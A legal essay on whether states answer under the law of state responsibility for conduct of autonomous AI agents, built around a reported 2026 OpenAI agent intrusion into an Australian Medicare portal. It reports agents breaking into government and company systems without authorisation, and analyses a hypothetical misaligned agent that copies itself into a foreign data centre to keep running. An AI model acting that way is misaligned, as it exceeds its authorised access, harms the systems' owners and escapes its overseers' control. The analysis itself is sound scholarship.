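# Attributing the conduct of autonomous AI systems to states under the law of state responsibility

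## What does it mean to attribute conduct to a state?

The law of state responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has broken its obligations to other states and what it then owes them. A state is an abstraction and can act only through others, so the law needs rules for deciding whose acts count as the state's, a step lawyers call attribution. These rules developed around the conduct of soldiers, ministers, police officers and rebels. A harder case arose in 2026, when a private company's AI agent broke into another country's government website. An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own to pursue a goal, using tools such as a browser or code.

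### The Medicare intrusion

In June 2026 researchers at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, gave one of their internal agents the mundane task of finding out how much the Australian government spends on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, then got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. This happened early on the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Most accounts use the US date.

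The agent retrieved both public and non-public files. In its later email to Services Australia, which runs the portal, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the Australian government also had no evidence of access to personal information, though its investigation was still running at the time. The known harm is therefore small, and the test file is the only change to the server that OpenAI described.

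Discovering and reporting the intrusion took longer than the intrusion itself. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from the break-in to 11 August, when OpenAI discovered it during a review of past agent activity, and another 30 days to 10 September, when the company told Australia. OpenAI sent the notice to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia saw it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York on 23 September, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting.

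OpenAI did not dispute the core of this. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach 'obviously unacceptable'* (2026), the company said its models "took actions we did not intend". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised that Australian government websites had been accessed without anyone's authorisation. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it acts in ways its developer and user did not intend and would not approve.

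Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) lists this episode with several others. In July, OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, a company whose site AI developers use to store and share code. In the spring, a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and made it a bulletin board for other agents. The list also includes four incidents that Anthropic acknowledged with its model Claude. Claude had hacked three companies during training, and the fourth incident came to light in September. Van Benthem observes that these incidents have so far involved companies, or companies and governments, but not relations between states.

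The Medicare case comes closest to that line because the victim was a government, but the other party was not. Cory Alpert writes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* (2026) that there is no suggestion Washington ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either. Alpert adds that Australia would have assumed the hack was a deliberate political choice if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese entity. That may be a sensible guess for a security service, but legally Australia would still have to prove the link to Moscow or Beijing, just as it would have to prove one to Washington.

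### What Australia would have to show

Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually known as the Articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is both attributable to it under international law and a breach of one of its international obligations. Under Article 1, the state is internationally responsible for every such act.

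The list deliberately omits intent and damage. The Articles are a general framework, and the obligations that govern states' ordinary dealings, including any about hacking, come from treaties and custom. According to the Commission's own explanation of the text, *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) (the Commentary), the existence of a wrongful act depends first on what the particular obligation requires and then on the framework conditions. A claimant must therefore prove intent or actual damage only if the obligation requires it.

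If the Medicare intrusion breached an obligation, it was most likely the duty to respect another state's sovereignty. Van Benthem explains that under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations, a state can violate this duty by infringing another state's territorial integrity, or by interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions. Governments still disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule of its own, but van Benthem sets that debate aside and assumes that it is.

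Even on that assumption, Australia's case looks weak on both grounds. The agent read files on a portal that publishes statistics and left a small file there, and there are no reports that the service stopped working or that officials could not do their jobs. A court could therefore dismiss a claim over the Medicare case without reaching attribution. A worse intrusion, such as one that corrupted benefit payments, would fit the second ground far better, but it would raise the same attribution problem, however much damage it did.

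### The standing of the Articles

The International Law Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly created to codify and develop international law. It worked on state responsibility for more than four decades before it adopted the Articles in August 2001 and sent them to the Assembly. The Articles are not a treaty, and states have never agreed on whether to turn them into one.

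In late 2025, states again debated whether to turn the Articles into a convention. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page for that session records a working group set up to examine the question. Speaking for the United States, Thornton (2025), in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, said the Articles offered "useful guidance" and that states were divided over whether to negotiate a convention or leave the text alone. Speaking for the United Kingdom, Reisman (2025), in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, ranked the Articles among the Commission's most important achievements. The Assembly passed its latest resolution on the subject that December, and the Articles have still not become a treaty.

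The Articles get their force from custom, meaning what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Articles 4 to 11, which cover attribution, reflect customary law, based on states' pleadings, court decisions and the agreement of leading scholars. It cites UN compilations of court and tribunal decisions, which list 163 cases with 392 references to the Articles between 2001 and January 2016. Three later compilations added 86, 83 and 88 decisions.

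Those figures show heavy use, but they cover all the Articles and do not prove that each attribution rule has the same standing. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide claim against Serbia, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, treated Articles 4 and 8 as customary law. It declined to decide whether the other attribution rules were too, since none of them applied to the facts. A claimant relying on state organs or state control can therefore cite the court directly, while a claimant using the other rules relies more on arbitral tribunals, state practice and scholarship. Those sources are still a respectable basis for a claim, and an American lawyer who wanted to defeat an Australian claim would probably do better to dispute the facts than the status of the rules.

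Under Article 55, states can also agree on special rules that displace the general ones in a particular field. Chen and colleagues note that the existence of a special attribution rule for cyber operations is contested, so the general rules are the ones to work with.

### Private conduct and the exceptions

By default, the conduct of private persons and companies is not attributed to the state. In the Commentary, the Commission gave two reasons for not holding a state responsible for the conduct of everyone connected to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. The first is that responsibility should cover only conduct that engages the state as an organisation. The second is that the law should recognise that people can act on their own account, without public authority behind them.

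In the Medicare case, therefore, OpenAI's conduct is not attributable to the United States merely because the company is American, has its headquarters in San Francisco, and is governed in much of what it does by American law. Similarly, a French tourist's shoplifting in Rome is not an act of France. Australia would need to show that the agent's conduct falls under one of the Articles that attribute conduct to a state.

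| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's |
|---|---|
| 4 | Organs of the state, such as ministries, courts and armed forces, whatever their rank |
| 5 | Outside persons or bodies that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity |
| 6 | Organs on loan from another state, when they exercise the borrowing state's governmental authority |
| 7 | Organs and empowered bodies acting in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions |
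| 8 | Persons or groups acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control |
| 9 | Persons who exercise governmental authority because the official authorities are absent or have failed, where the circumstances call for it |
| 10 | Rebels who become the new government or found a new state |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own |

Articles 6, 9 and 10 deal with officials lent by another state, collapsed governments and successful rebellions, and nothing in the Medicare case resembles these. That leaves four grounds for attribution: organs, delegated authority, instructions or control, and later adoption. Article 7 prevents a state from avoiding attribution because an official or empowered body exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions, so it helps Australia only if OpenAI, or its agent, already falls under Article 4 or 5. All of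 these rules also presuppose that a human being acted, which is a separate difficulty when the actor is an AI agent.

A state may separately be responsible for breaching its own duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable steps against harm by private actors. Australia would then be complaining about what the American government failed to do, and the agent's conduct would remain private.

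### Who did it, who gets the blame, and who is responsible

Reporting on cyberattacks usually uses "attribution" in a technical or political sense rather than the legal one. Chen and colleagues distinguish legal attribution from technical attribution, which uses forensic work to trace an operation to its origin, methods and infrastructure, and from political attribution, in which a government publicly blames someone, often on the basis of intelligence. Technical findings supply evidence for a legal claim but do not establish responsibility by themselves, and public blame does neither.

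In most cyber disputes, the hard part is technical. Attackers use false trails and proxies, and the victim state may never be sure whose machines were involved. In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records and reported it, and the prime minister then blamed the company by name. Australia knows whose system it was, roughly what it did, and when, but it lacks a fact that connects the company's system to the American state. Better forensics on the portal will not produce that fact if no such connection existed.

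### What responsibility would bring

If Australia could establish both elements, Part Two of the Articles would require the United States to stop the wrongful act if it was still going on, and to offer assurances against repetition if the circumstances called for them. The United States would also have to make full reparation for the injury. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation for damage that can be valued in money, or giving satisfaction for injuries that money does not repair. Satisfaction may consist of an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology.

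Cessation would matter little here, because the intrusion ended months before anyone in Canberra heard of it. Compensation might cover the cost of investigating and securing the portal, but no total is public. Stone asked what the response had cost in staff time and outside help, and nobody could say. Assurances about future agents would probably matter most to Australia, along with an apology. OpenAI has already apologised, but a company's apology does not count as satisfaction from a state.

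The more serious consequence is that the injured state may take countermeasures. These are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a trade obligation owed to the responsible state, used to push that state into meeting its duties. They must be proportionate and must not involve force. The injured state must first call on the responsible state to comply and, in ordinary cases, give notice and offer to negotiate.

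Countermeasures require an earlier wrongful act attributable to the state they target, as Chen and colleagues stress. A government that takes them therefore bears the risk of being wrong about attribution. If Australia suspended a treaty obligation towards the United States over the Medicare intrusion, and a tribunal later found that the agent's conduct was not attributable to the United States, Australia would have broken international law. Merely unfriendly steps, such as cancelling a ministerial visit or declining to buy American AI, carry no such risk because they are lawful regardless of attribution.

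### Why OpenAI is not answerable under these rules

The simplest answer would be to hold the company responsible and not the United States. Rajesh Veeraraghavan of Georgetown University argues in Hall (2026), *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, that responsibility for such incidents should rest solely with the companies that made the agents.

The Articles offer no means of holding a company itself responsible, because they deal with the responsibility of states. The duty to respect another country's sovereignty is also one that states owe each other, so OpenAI does not owe it to Australia and cannot breach it. Investment treaties do give companies rights they can enforce against governments, and some other treaties oblige states to make companies liable under national law. But no general body of international rules makes a company responsible to a foreign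 state in the way another state would be.

The remaining option is domestic law. The Australian government asked for advice on whether the intrusion involved any offences and whether to refer it to the federal police, Coker reported, and Albanese promised legal consequences. Both steps treat OpenAI as a company that may have broken Australian law. This may well be more practical, although Hall found that nobody had yet taken a case about this kind of autonomous hacking to court. A conviction or fine would bind OpenAI but would not create any obligation for the United States towards Australia.

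## Can an act that no human chose be an act of a state?

The attribution rules all assume that somebody acted. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's researchers ran an agent without the usual safeguards and gave it a question about spending on medicines, but none of them chose to enter an Australian government server. If a state had been in OpenAI's place, its lawyers could have argued that there was no act of the state, because no human decided on the intrusion. That argument has some support in the Commentary, and legal scholars have debated it for several years, mostly in relation to weapons.

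### Where the human being comes in

Article 2 refers to "conduct consisting of an action or omission" without specifying whose conduct it is. Only the Commentary mentions human beings. In it, the Commission wrote that any act of the state must involve something that a person or group did or failed to do. It also quoted a 1923 opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, that states "can act only by and through their agents and representatives".

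The attribution rules in Articles 4 and 5 refer to a "person or entity", and Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons". Only "entity" is broad enough to include a machine, but Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, reads it as a collective body made up of people, which is surely what the drafters meant. Domestic courts have reasoned similarly about legal personhood. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, describes a 2015 New York case in which the judge refused to treat two chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, as legal persons and accepted that corporations, which do have that status, "are still composed of humans".

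It is less clear how much the Commentary's sentence about human action would help a defendant state. The Commission was explaining that a state is a legal person and "cannot act of itself". It was contrasting people with an abstraction, not with software, so a court could fairly read the sentence as describing how states acted in 2001. In the next paragraph, which also helps a claimant, the Commission wrote that the crucial point is that an event is "sufficiently connected" to conduct attributable to the state. On that wording, a human being must have acted but need not have chosen the harmful event. For example, a sailor who lays a mine has acted, even if it explodes weeks later under a ship the sailor has never heard of.

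Unlike a mine, an autonomous AI system selects its own steps, and scholars disagree about what connects a human act to the harm such a system causes.

### Boutin's search for a human decision

Boutin reads the Commentary's sentence strictly, to mean that human conduct is a precondition of state responsibility. A state therefore cannot be responsible for a harmful outcome that originates in no human act or omission. Boutin also requires that the human conduct caused the breach or helped to cause it, which the Commentary does not spell out.

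Some AI systems make it hard to show that their operator contributed any conduct that could be attributed to a state. These systems work faster than anyone can follow, and neither their users nor their developers can fully explain their outputs. People who must approve a machine's recommendations also tend simply to approve them, a habit called automation bias. Boutin argues that if an operator formally supervises a system but has no real ability to change what it does, the operator has arguably not contributed any such conduct.

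Other writers had considered attribution straightforward because everything soldiers do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct, whether or not they use AI. Boutin replies that this rule applies only if there is human conduct to attribute, and that when AI is involved, it is unclear whether there is any.

The solution is to look at the earlier human decisions to design the system, buy it, and use it in a particular place within particular limits. A decision to deploy a system without checking its reliability can contribute directly to a later violation. Boutin therefore focuses on the conduct of commanders, officials and developers rather than that of the operator, and applies this approach to four scenarios.

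| How the AI works | Example | Whose conduct is attributed to the state |
|---|---|---|
| An operator genuinely controls it | Object recognition that helps an operator who can also see the scene | The operator's |
| It runs by itself once activated | Air defence in automatic mode, firing at incoming threats within set limits | That of the military or political decision-makers who deployed it and set the limits |
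| It advises an operator who formally decides | Software that suggests targets | The operator's, or the decision-makers' if the operator's control was superficial |
| It is an independent agent beyond human control | None; Boutin treats this as speculation about the future | Possibly no human's, but perhaps the AI's own |

In each of the first three scenarios, a state is responsible, and Boutin concludes that military AI creates no responsibility gap for states. In the last scenario, however, people have come to regard an advanced AI as an independent and perhaps sentient entity, and its link to any human conduct might be too weak to support attribution. A court could then attribute the AI's conduct directly to the state under Article 8, by treating the AI as an agent acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

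Boutin raises this possibility but argues against it, because it would require lawyers to think of AI systems as independent agents with some degree of subjectivity and would support the idea that they have moral agency or legal personality. Boutin would rather keep human beings in the framework. Not everyone will share this objection to the consequences, since the law already treats shipping companies as persons without anyone thinking they have an inner life. A better objection is that the text of Article 8 covers persons and groups of persons, and an AI system is neither. It is also odd to attribute a system's conduct to a state on the ground that the state controls it, when the system is in this scenario because it has escaped human control.

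### An AI with a goal nobody gave it

The Medicare agent used means its users had not approved, but as far as anyone has reported, it was pursuing the goal they had set. A misaligned AI could depart further from its users' wishes. Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI agent to schedule fuel deliveries, and training has given the agent a tendency to keep itself running. The agent breaks into another country's government data centre and stores copies of itself there. No official wanted this, and it is unrelated to the task the agent was given.

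Under Boutin's method, there is still a human decision, because somebody at the ministry adopted the system and connected it to the internet. If they did so without testing it, the case resembles Boutin's example of careless deployment. If they tested it thoroughly and found nothing wrong, their only remaining contribution is switching it on. Boutin does not say how small a human contribution can be and still count. A defendant state would argue that the fuel agent belongs in the last row of the table, and the claimant that it belongs in the second.

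### Gaeta's answer: the user acted

Gaeta sees no such difficulty and treats AI systems as tools of the people who use them, however unpredictable the systems become. Gaeta discusses what the US Department of Defense calls unintended engagements, in which an autonomous weapon strikes something its operator did not intend to hit. When a soldier launches an attack with such a weapon, the launch is the soldier's act. If the weapon then fails and hits civilians, the failure may affect whether the soldier is guilty of a war crime, but not whether the soldier acted. The same is true of a conventional weapon that goes astray.

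Gaeta cites an example from ordinary criminal law, the conviction of a Tesla driver whose car killed two people while on Autopilot in a Los Angeles suburb in 2019. The conviction fits the tool view, but it is weak evidence about unsupervised agents because the driver had a duty to keep watching the road.

The more important part of the argument is that attribution does not depend on causation. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist whose reports shaped the attribution rules, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". The Commission followed him, writing in the Commentary that international law sets its own tests for attribution and that a factual causal link is not enough by itself. For Gaeta, conduct belongs to the state when the people concerned were acting to perform one of the state's functions, whether or not they caused the breach. On this view, if soldiers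 deploy an intelligent weapon, it does not matter that the breach resulted from something the weapon did autonomously.

Gaeta also finds Boutin's scenarios inconsistent. If the decision to deploy automatic air defence is close enough to the harm, it is hard to see why the decision to deploy a more advanced system is not. And if causation covers that decision too, it no longer excludes anything and might as well be dropped. This seems right and is the most damaging point against Boutin's scheme.

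The two scholars agree more than Gaeta's essay suggests, though. Both would hold the state responsible for the conduct of any weapon now in service. Gaeta presents attribution under Article 8 as Boutin's proposed solution, but Boutin warns against it. Gaeta also describes the last scenario as covering any weapon that runs without an operator being able to intervene. Boutin covers weapons that run by themselves in the air defence example, and reserves the last scenario for something much stranger.

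Causation still has a role. The Commentary requires the event to be "sufficiently connected" to the state's conduct, and Gaeta accepts that the obligation itself may require proof of causation. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) treats causation and foreseeability as central to judging cyber operations that use AI. It separates factual causation (whether the harm would have happened anyway) from legal causation (whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility). Because it discusses the ban on the use of force, it bears more on whether a state broke a rule than on whose conduct it was. A state might therefore lose on attribution and still argue that nobody could have foreseen the result, though whether that defence works depends on the obligation.

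The fuel agent is a harder case for Gaeta's view than an errant missile. In the missile case, the human act and the wrong are of the same kind, since somebody launched an attack and an attack hit the wrong people. The defence ministry official scheduled fuel deliveries, which nobody would ordinarily describe as breaking into a data centre. Gaeta extends the argument beyond weapons to "any intelligent system" deployed by people whose conduct is attributable to the state, and the official was plainly doing the state's business. On that reasoning, the state would be responsible for the break-in. This is probably the right result, but it rests on a general remark in an essay about armed conflict, where the rules bind the warring states directly and the user has already chosen violence.

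Gaeta's practical worry does apply to the fuel agent. Military operations are already secretive, and a state that could blame inexplicable software would have another way to avoid responsibility. A government that had tested its agent badly would have a strong incentive to say that the agent had developed its own goals.

### Tools with programmed goals

Samuli Haataja defends a similar view about software in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). Software is closer to the Medicare case than missiles are. One of Haataja's examples is Mayhem, a program that defended its own server while attacking others. Its developers had programmed its overall goal and the techniques available to it, but its decisions about whether to patch a weakness often surprised them. The other example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges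 at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and worked without live instructions once inside.

Haataja takes autonomy to mean that a system can, without further instructions, achieve goals its operator gave it earlier. Autonomy therefore changes the link of control between people and software but does not break it. If a state organ uses such a program, the state is still responsible even when the effects are unpredictable. Haataja adds that breaching another state's sovereignty requires no intent, so saying that it meant no harm would not help the state.

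This reasoning fits the Medicare agent well. Its users gave it a goal, and it pursued that goal in a way they did not expect, much as Mayhem did. The reasoning fits the fuel agent less easily, because the definition assumes that a human supplied the goal. People design the training process, but nobody specifies a tendency that emerges from it. Haataja could still rely on the fact that an official used the software with the state's authority, but that is essentially Gaeta's argument, and it does not depend on the programmed goal.

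### Pacholska's proposal: the weapon as an agent

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees with Gaeta's conclusion about current law and illustrates it with a hypothetical case. A state guards a military base near the front with a weapon system that can identify and fire on approaching people. One night, villagers flee a nearby attack, carrying machetes for protection. They do not respond to lights and audio warnings and keep walking towards the base. The system, which needs no human confirmation, fires on them.

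The law of war places its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack. In Pacholska's analysis, the commander therefore commits the wrongful act by employing such a weapon. A commander is an organ of the state, so the act is the state's, and nobody has to prove fault or a causal link between the act and the harm.

Pacholska nevertheless thinks this may become unfair to commanders. A weapon might pass its legal review and tests, then malfunction in conditions just like the test conditions. As long as the state's responsibility depends on the commander having acted wrongfully, the commander would face disciplinary or criminal charges for an accident nobody could have prevented. Pacholska therefore proposes treating a fully autonomous weapon as an agent of the state in its own right and applying the rules for state organs to it.

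The proposal relies on a 1949 opinion of the International Court of Justice on injuries to United Nations staff. The court defined an agent of the UN "in the most liberal sense" as "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska sees nothing in this definition that would prevent applying it to an object, but the word "person" looks like an obstacle. Pacholska expressly presents it as *de lege ferenda*, a claim about what the law ought to be rather than what it is. The proposal is also confined to state responsibility and gives machines no moral agency or legal standing, which answers much of Boutin's objection.

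The argument from fairness is weaker than it looks. Pacholska accepts that a state can be responsible without anyone being at fault. A court could therefore attribute the commander's decision to the state without treating the weapon as an agent, even if a military tribunal found nothing to punish.

The proposal is more useful in the case of the fuel agent. If the agent is itself an agent of the state in the legal sense, no one has to find an official whose choice led to the break-in. But states answer for their officials only when those officials act in an official capacity, and a customs officer who burgles a house on a day off acts privately. It is unclear whether software that copies itself for its own ends is acting in its official capacity as the ministry's scheduler or privately. Pacholska leaves open how the rules for organs would apply to non-human agents and calls for more research.

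In 2013, Alessandro Guarino made a related suggestion for cyber agents, which Gaeta finds unconvincing. Guarino proposed that states recognise autonomous software as state agents, with mandatory signatures or watermarks in the code to help distinguish civil from military programs. These marks might help identify a state's own software, at least if attackers left them in place.

### Lee's doubt

Jaemin Lee is more sceptical, and Rohit Gupta quotes and answers Lee's position in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024). Lee holds that lawyers cannot settle state responsibility for AI until they settle what AI is. In Lee's view, increasingly autonomous systems may escape human control so far that they warrant legal personhood, and it would then be problematic to hold a creator or owner responsible for actions they neither knew about nor controlled. Lee also suggests that "organ" or "entity"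 in the Articles might cover an AI system to which a state has delegated authority.

Gupta rejects the suggestion about organs because the Articles use these words to identify the human beings behind the conduct. Pacholska and Haataja argue that nothing forbids treating an AI as an agent, but Gupta thinks this is not enough without a basis in existing law. Gupta agrees with Gaeta that Boutin was wrong to rely on causation, but finds Boutin's difficulty with fully autonomous systems understandable, because the rules cover human beings, whom such systems only resemble.

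For those systems, Gupta proposes relying on a state's duty to prevent harm from its territory. That duty may be useful, but it doesn't make the machine's act an act of the state. Gupta therefore partly concedes Lee's doubt on the main question here, and the post ends by accepting that AI may one day become too independent for attribution to a state to make sense.

Lee's concern about knowledge and control carries less weight because state responsibility does not generally require fault. A ministry's ignorance of what its fuel agent was doing is therefore no general defence. Giving the agent legal personhood might not relieve the state of responsibility either, since officials are persons and states are still responsible for their conduct.

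Pacholska and Gupta both wrote that fully autonomous systems did not yet exist, but that is now less certain. Sari's *Autonomous Lethal Drones* discusses a June 2026 *New Scientist* report that Ukraine's armed forces had tested fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers once, in mid-2024. The drones may not meet Pacholska's definition, which requires a weapon that can change its own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework. But the incidents of 2026 show that even AI agents in ordinary research and testing can take harmful steps that nobody chose.

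### When the humans work for a company

Nearly all of this debate concerns states that use AI themselves. In such cases, Boutin treats the relevant conduct as that of the general or minister who deployed the system, rather than the soldier who operated it. All of them are part of the state, so it makes little difference to the claimant whose conduct a court chooses.

In the Medicare case, the same method leads first to the researchers who gave the agent its task, then to the managers who let it run without the usual safeguards, and then to the engineers who trained it. Australia could easily satisfy the Commentary's sentence about human beings, but all these people work for OpenAI. If the fuel agent belonged to a private haulier, the search would likewise end with the staff of the haulier or of the company that built the agent.

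The other theories lead to the same conclusion. If the agent is a tool, its user was a company, not a state. Pacholska's proposal covers weapons that a state fields, and the United States did not field this agent. If AI systems became legal persons, as Lee contemplates, OpenAI's agent would presumably be a private person, whose conduct is attributable to the state only if one of the attribution rules applies.

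Part of the confusion arises because "autonomous" has two meanings. Antunes points out in *Artificial intelligence as a new actor of international security?* that in the law of attribution, autonomy means independence from a state, and that the law presumes private bodies to be independent until someone proves otherwise. Engineers use the word to mean independence from a human operator. A navy's drone can be autonomous in the engineer's sense and still belong entirely to the state. OpenAI's agent acted without step-by-step human instructions, but it also belonged to a company that the law presumes to be independent of the United States. Australia would have to rebut that presumption to attribute the agent's conduct to the United States, even if an OpenAI employee had typed every command.

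Gaeta's argument about causation helps a claim against a state that runs its own AI, but it works against Australia here. If a person's conduct can be the state's without having caused the breach, then a state's role in causing a breach is also not enough to make someone else's conduct its own. Suppose American officials had approved a data centre that the agent needed to run. The intrusion would not have happened without their decision, but OpenAI's researchers would still not have been performing a function of the American state.

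Boutin's method helps a claimant slightly more, because the claimant can look for human decisions beyond the company, among the officials who approved the data centre or those who could have regulated OpenAI and did not. But this search leads to the officials' own conduct, so Boutin deals with private developers under the state's duties to prevent harm, not under attribution.

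## Does a state answer for an AI system that its own organs operate?

Australia's main difficulty in the Medicare case is that the agent belonged to a company. If an American government department had run the same agent, attribution would have been fairly easy, even if nobody in the department wanted the intrusion. Under Article 4(1), the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, and under Article 7 this remains true when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

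### Organs, large and small

An organ can exercise legislative, executive, judicial or any other functions, hold any rank, and belong to central, regional or local government. After the Second World War, claims commissions treated the acts of mayors and police officers as acts of the state. The same rule applies in federal states. When Germany tried to stop an execution in Arizona in 1999, the International Court of Justice held that the governor had to comply with the international undertakings of the United States. A county health office that runs an AI agent can therefore expose its country to a claim over the agent's conduct, just as an army can.

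It also doesn't matter whether the organ's conduct was commercial. A ministry that licenses software on ordinary business terms is still an organ when it signs the contract and when it uses the software. A government cannot avoid attribution by denying a body official status in its own law if the body in fact acts as one of its organs. These rules do not appear to cover OpenAI, because it is formally private. Whether a court could treat a company as an organ because it depends completely on a government is a question about state control.

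### Soldiers who disobey

Lawyers call conduct *ultra vires* when it exceeds authority or breaks instructions. The rule in Article 7 comes largely from claims about soldiers and police, and two awards against Mexico show how far the rule extends.

In *Youmans*, a claims commission set up by the United States and Mexico held Mexico responsible for the deaths of three Americans in Angangueo in 1880. A mob had surrounded the house they were in, and the mayor sent troops to disperse it, but the soldiers fired on the house instead. The commission rejected Mexico's argument that it was not responsible for soldiers who had disobeyed their orders. Soldiers who loot or kill civilians are always breaking some rule, so on that argument no state would ever be responsible for them. These soldiers had also been on duty, with their commanding officer present.

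*Caire*, decided by a French-Mexican commission in 1929, is more extreme. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from Caire, a French national. When that failed, they took him to the local barracks and shot him. This was plainly not army business, but the commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that their status gave them. It would have excused Mexico only if the act had had no connection with the officers' official function.

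State responsibility therefore has a limit, but one that is generous to claimants. In *Mallén*, one official committed two acts against the same victim, and the claims commission treated the first as private and the second as official, although abusive. The International Law Commission described the test as whether the person acted with apparent authority. It added that a tribunal may not need to distinguish private from official conduct if the misconduct was so systematic or recurrent that the state knew or should have known of it and should have stepped in.

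The International Law Commission also recorded Spain's 1898 argument that, without the rule, there would usually be no practical way to prove whether an agent had acted on orders. That argument is at least as strong for AI, because the state that runs a system holds the instructions and the logs, and even its own engineers may be unable to explain why the system departed from what they asked.

### Disobedient soldier or faulty weapon?

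If an army or a ministry runs a misaligned AI system that does something nobody there wanted, the system can be compared to a soldier who departed from instructions and did harm while in government service. Article 7 would then apply fairly directly, if a court were willing to treat software as an organ or part of one.

*Caire* suggests that the requirement of official capacity is a low bar in the case of the fuel-scheduling agent that copied itself into a foreign data centre. The officers in *Caire* also had an aim of their own, and their use of their position to pursue it counted against Mexico. The fuel agent would have used the ministry's computers, network connection and credentials, and unlike an officer it is never off duty. Apparent authority fits less well, because the data centre's owner may have seen only anonymous traffic. But military hackers also hide who they work for, and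 nobody would call their operations private for that reason.

Gaeta instead describes the system as a faulty weapon and treats the officials who deployed it as the ones who acted. Article 4 is then enough by itself to attribute the conduct to the state. States have paid for accidents with weapons. In 1906 a bullet from rifle practice aboard a French warship fatally wounded an American officer whose ship was entering the Chinese harbour of Chefoo, and the United States obtained reparation. During the First World War, German and French airmen negligently bombed two Swiss towns, and their governments undertook to make reparation.

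Neither description fits an AI system well. A misaligned agent may select targets, and occasionally goals, that no user gave it, which a rifle does not do. Nor would the threat of a court-martial deter it from breaking an order, as it might deter a soldier. But this poor fit does little to help a defendant state. The state would have to argue that the system was too independent to be a tool and too mindless to be in its service, and that the officials who connected it to the internet had done nothing relevant to the state's responsibility. A tribunal would probably reject that combination of arguments, if only because of Gaeta's worry about governments that blame inexplicable software.

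Marques, writing on the International Law Blog, also relies on Article 7, and argues that a state that develops, acquires or deploys AI for cyber operations assumes responsibility for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. This standard is narrower than Article 7, which does not mention foreseeability. Mexico's responsibility in *Caire* did not depend on whether anyone could have predicted the murder.

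### Why Article 8 is the wrong starting point

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that when a state's own organ fields an autonomous system, Article 4 applies whatever carried out the individual action. Article 8, the rule on instructions, direction or control, matters in their view only if the state works through somebody outside it, even though autonomous systems are hard to control. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) add in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that using Article 8 against a state's own organ makes the claimant's case harder, because the claimant must then meet a demanding test of control over the specific operation.

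The choice between Article 4 and Article 8 matters most for misaligned systems. The International Law Commission wrote that attribution through direction or control, the basis of Article 8, does not extend to peripheral conduct that escaped the state's control. A state could therefore have a good defence under Article 8 if it argued that its AI agent had escaped its control, but the same argument is no defence to attribution under Article 4.

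Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, reaches the same result for armed conflict. The Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armed forces are state organs, so what they do with AI is attributable to their states. Attribution becomes complicated when a non-state armed group such as Hamas uses AI.

Nayak and colleagues also draft a treaty clause that is, oddly, narrower than existing law. It makes a state responsible for what an autonomous cyber system does within the parameters of its authorisation, even if no human chose the target. The state avoids responsibility if it shows both that the system scored above a threshold for meaningful human control and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed parameters. Article 7 contains no such exception. An agent that breaks its limits is in much the same position as the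 soldiers in *Youmans*, so existing law would hold even a careful state responsible.

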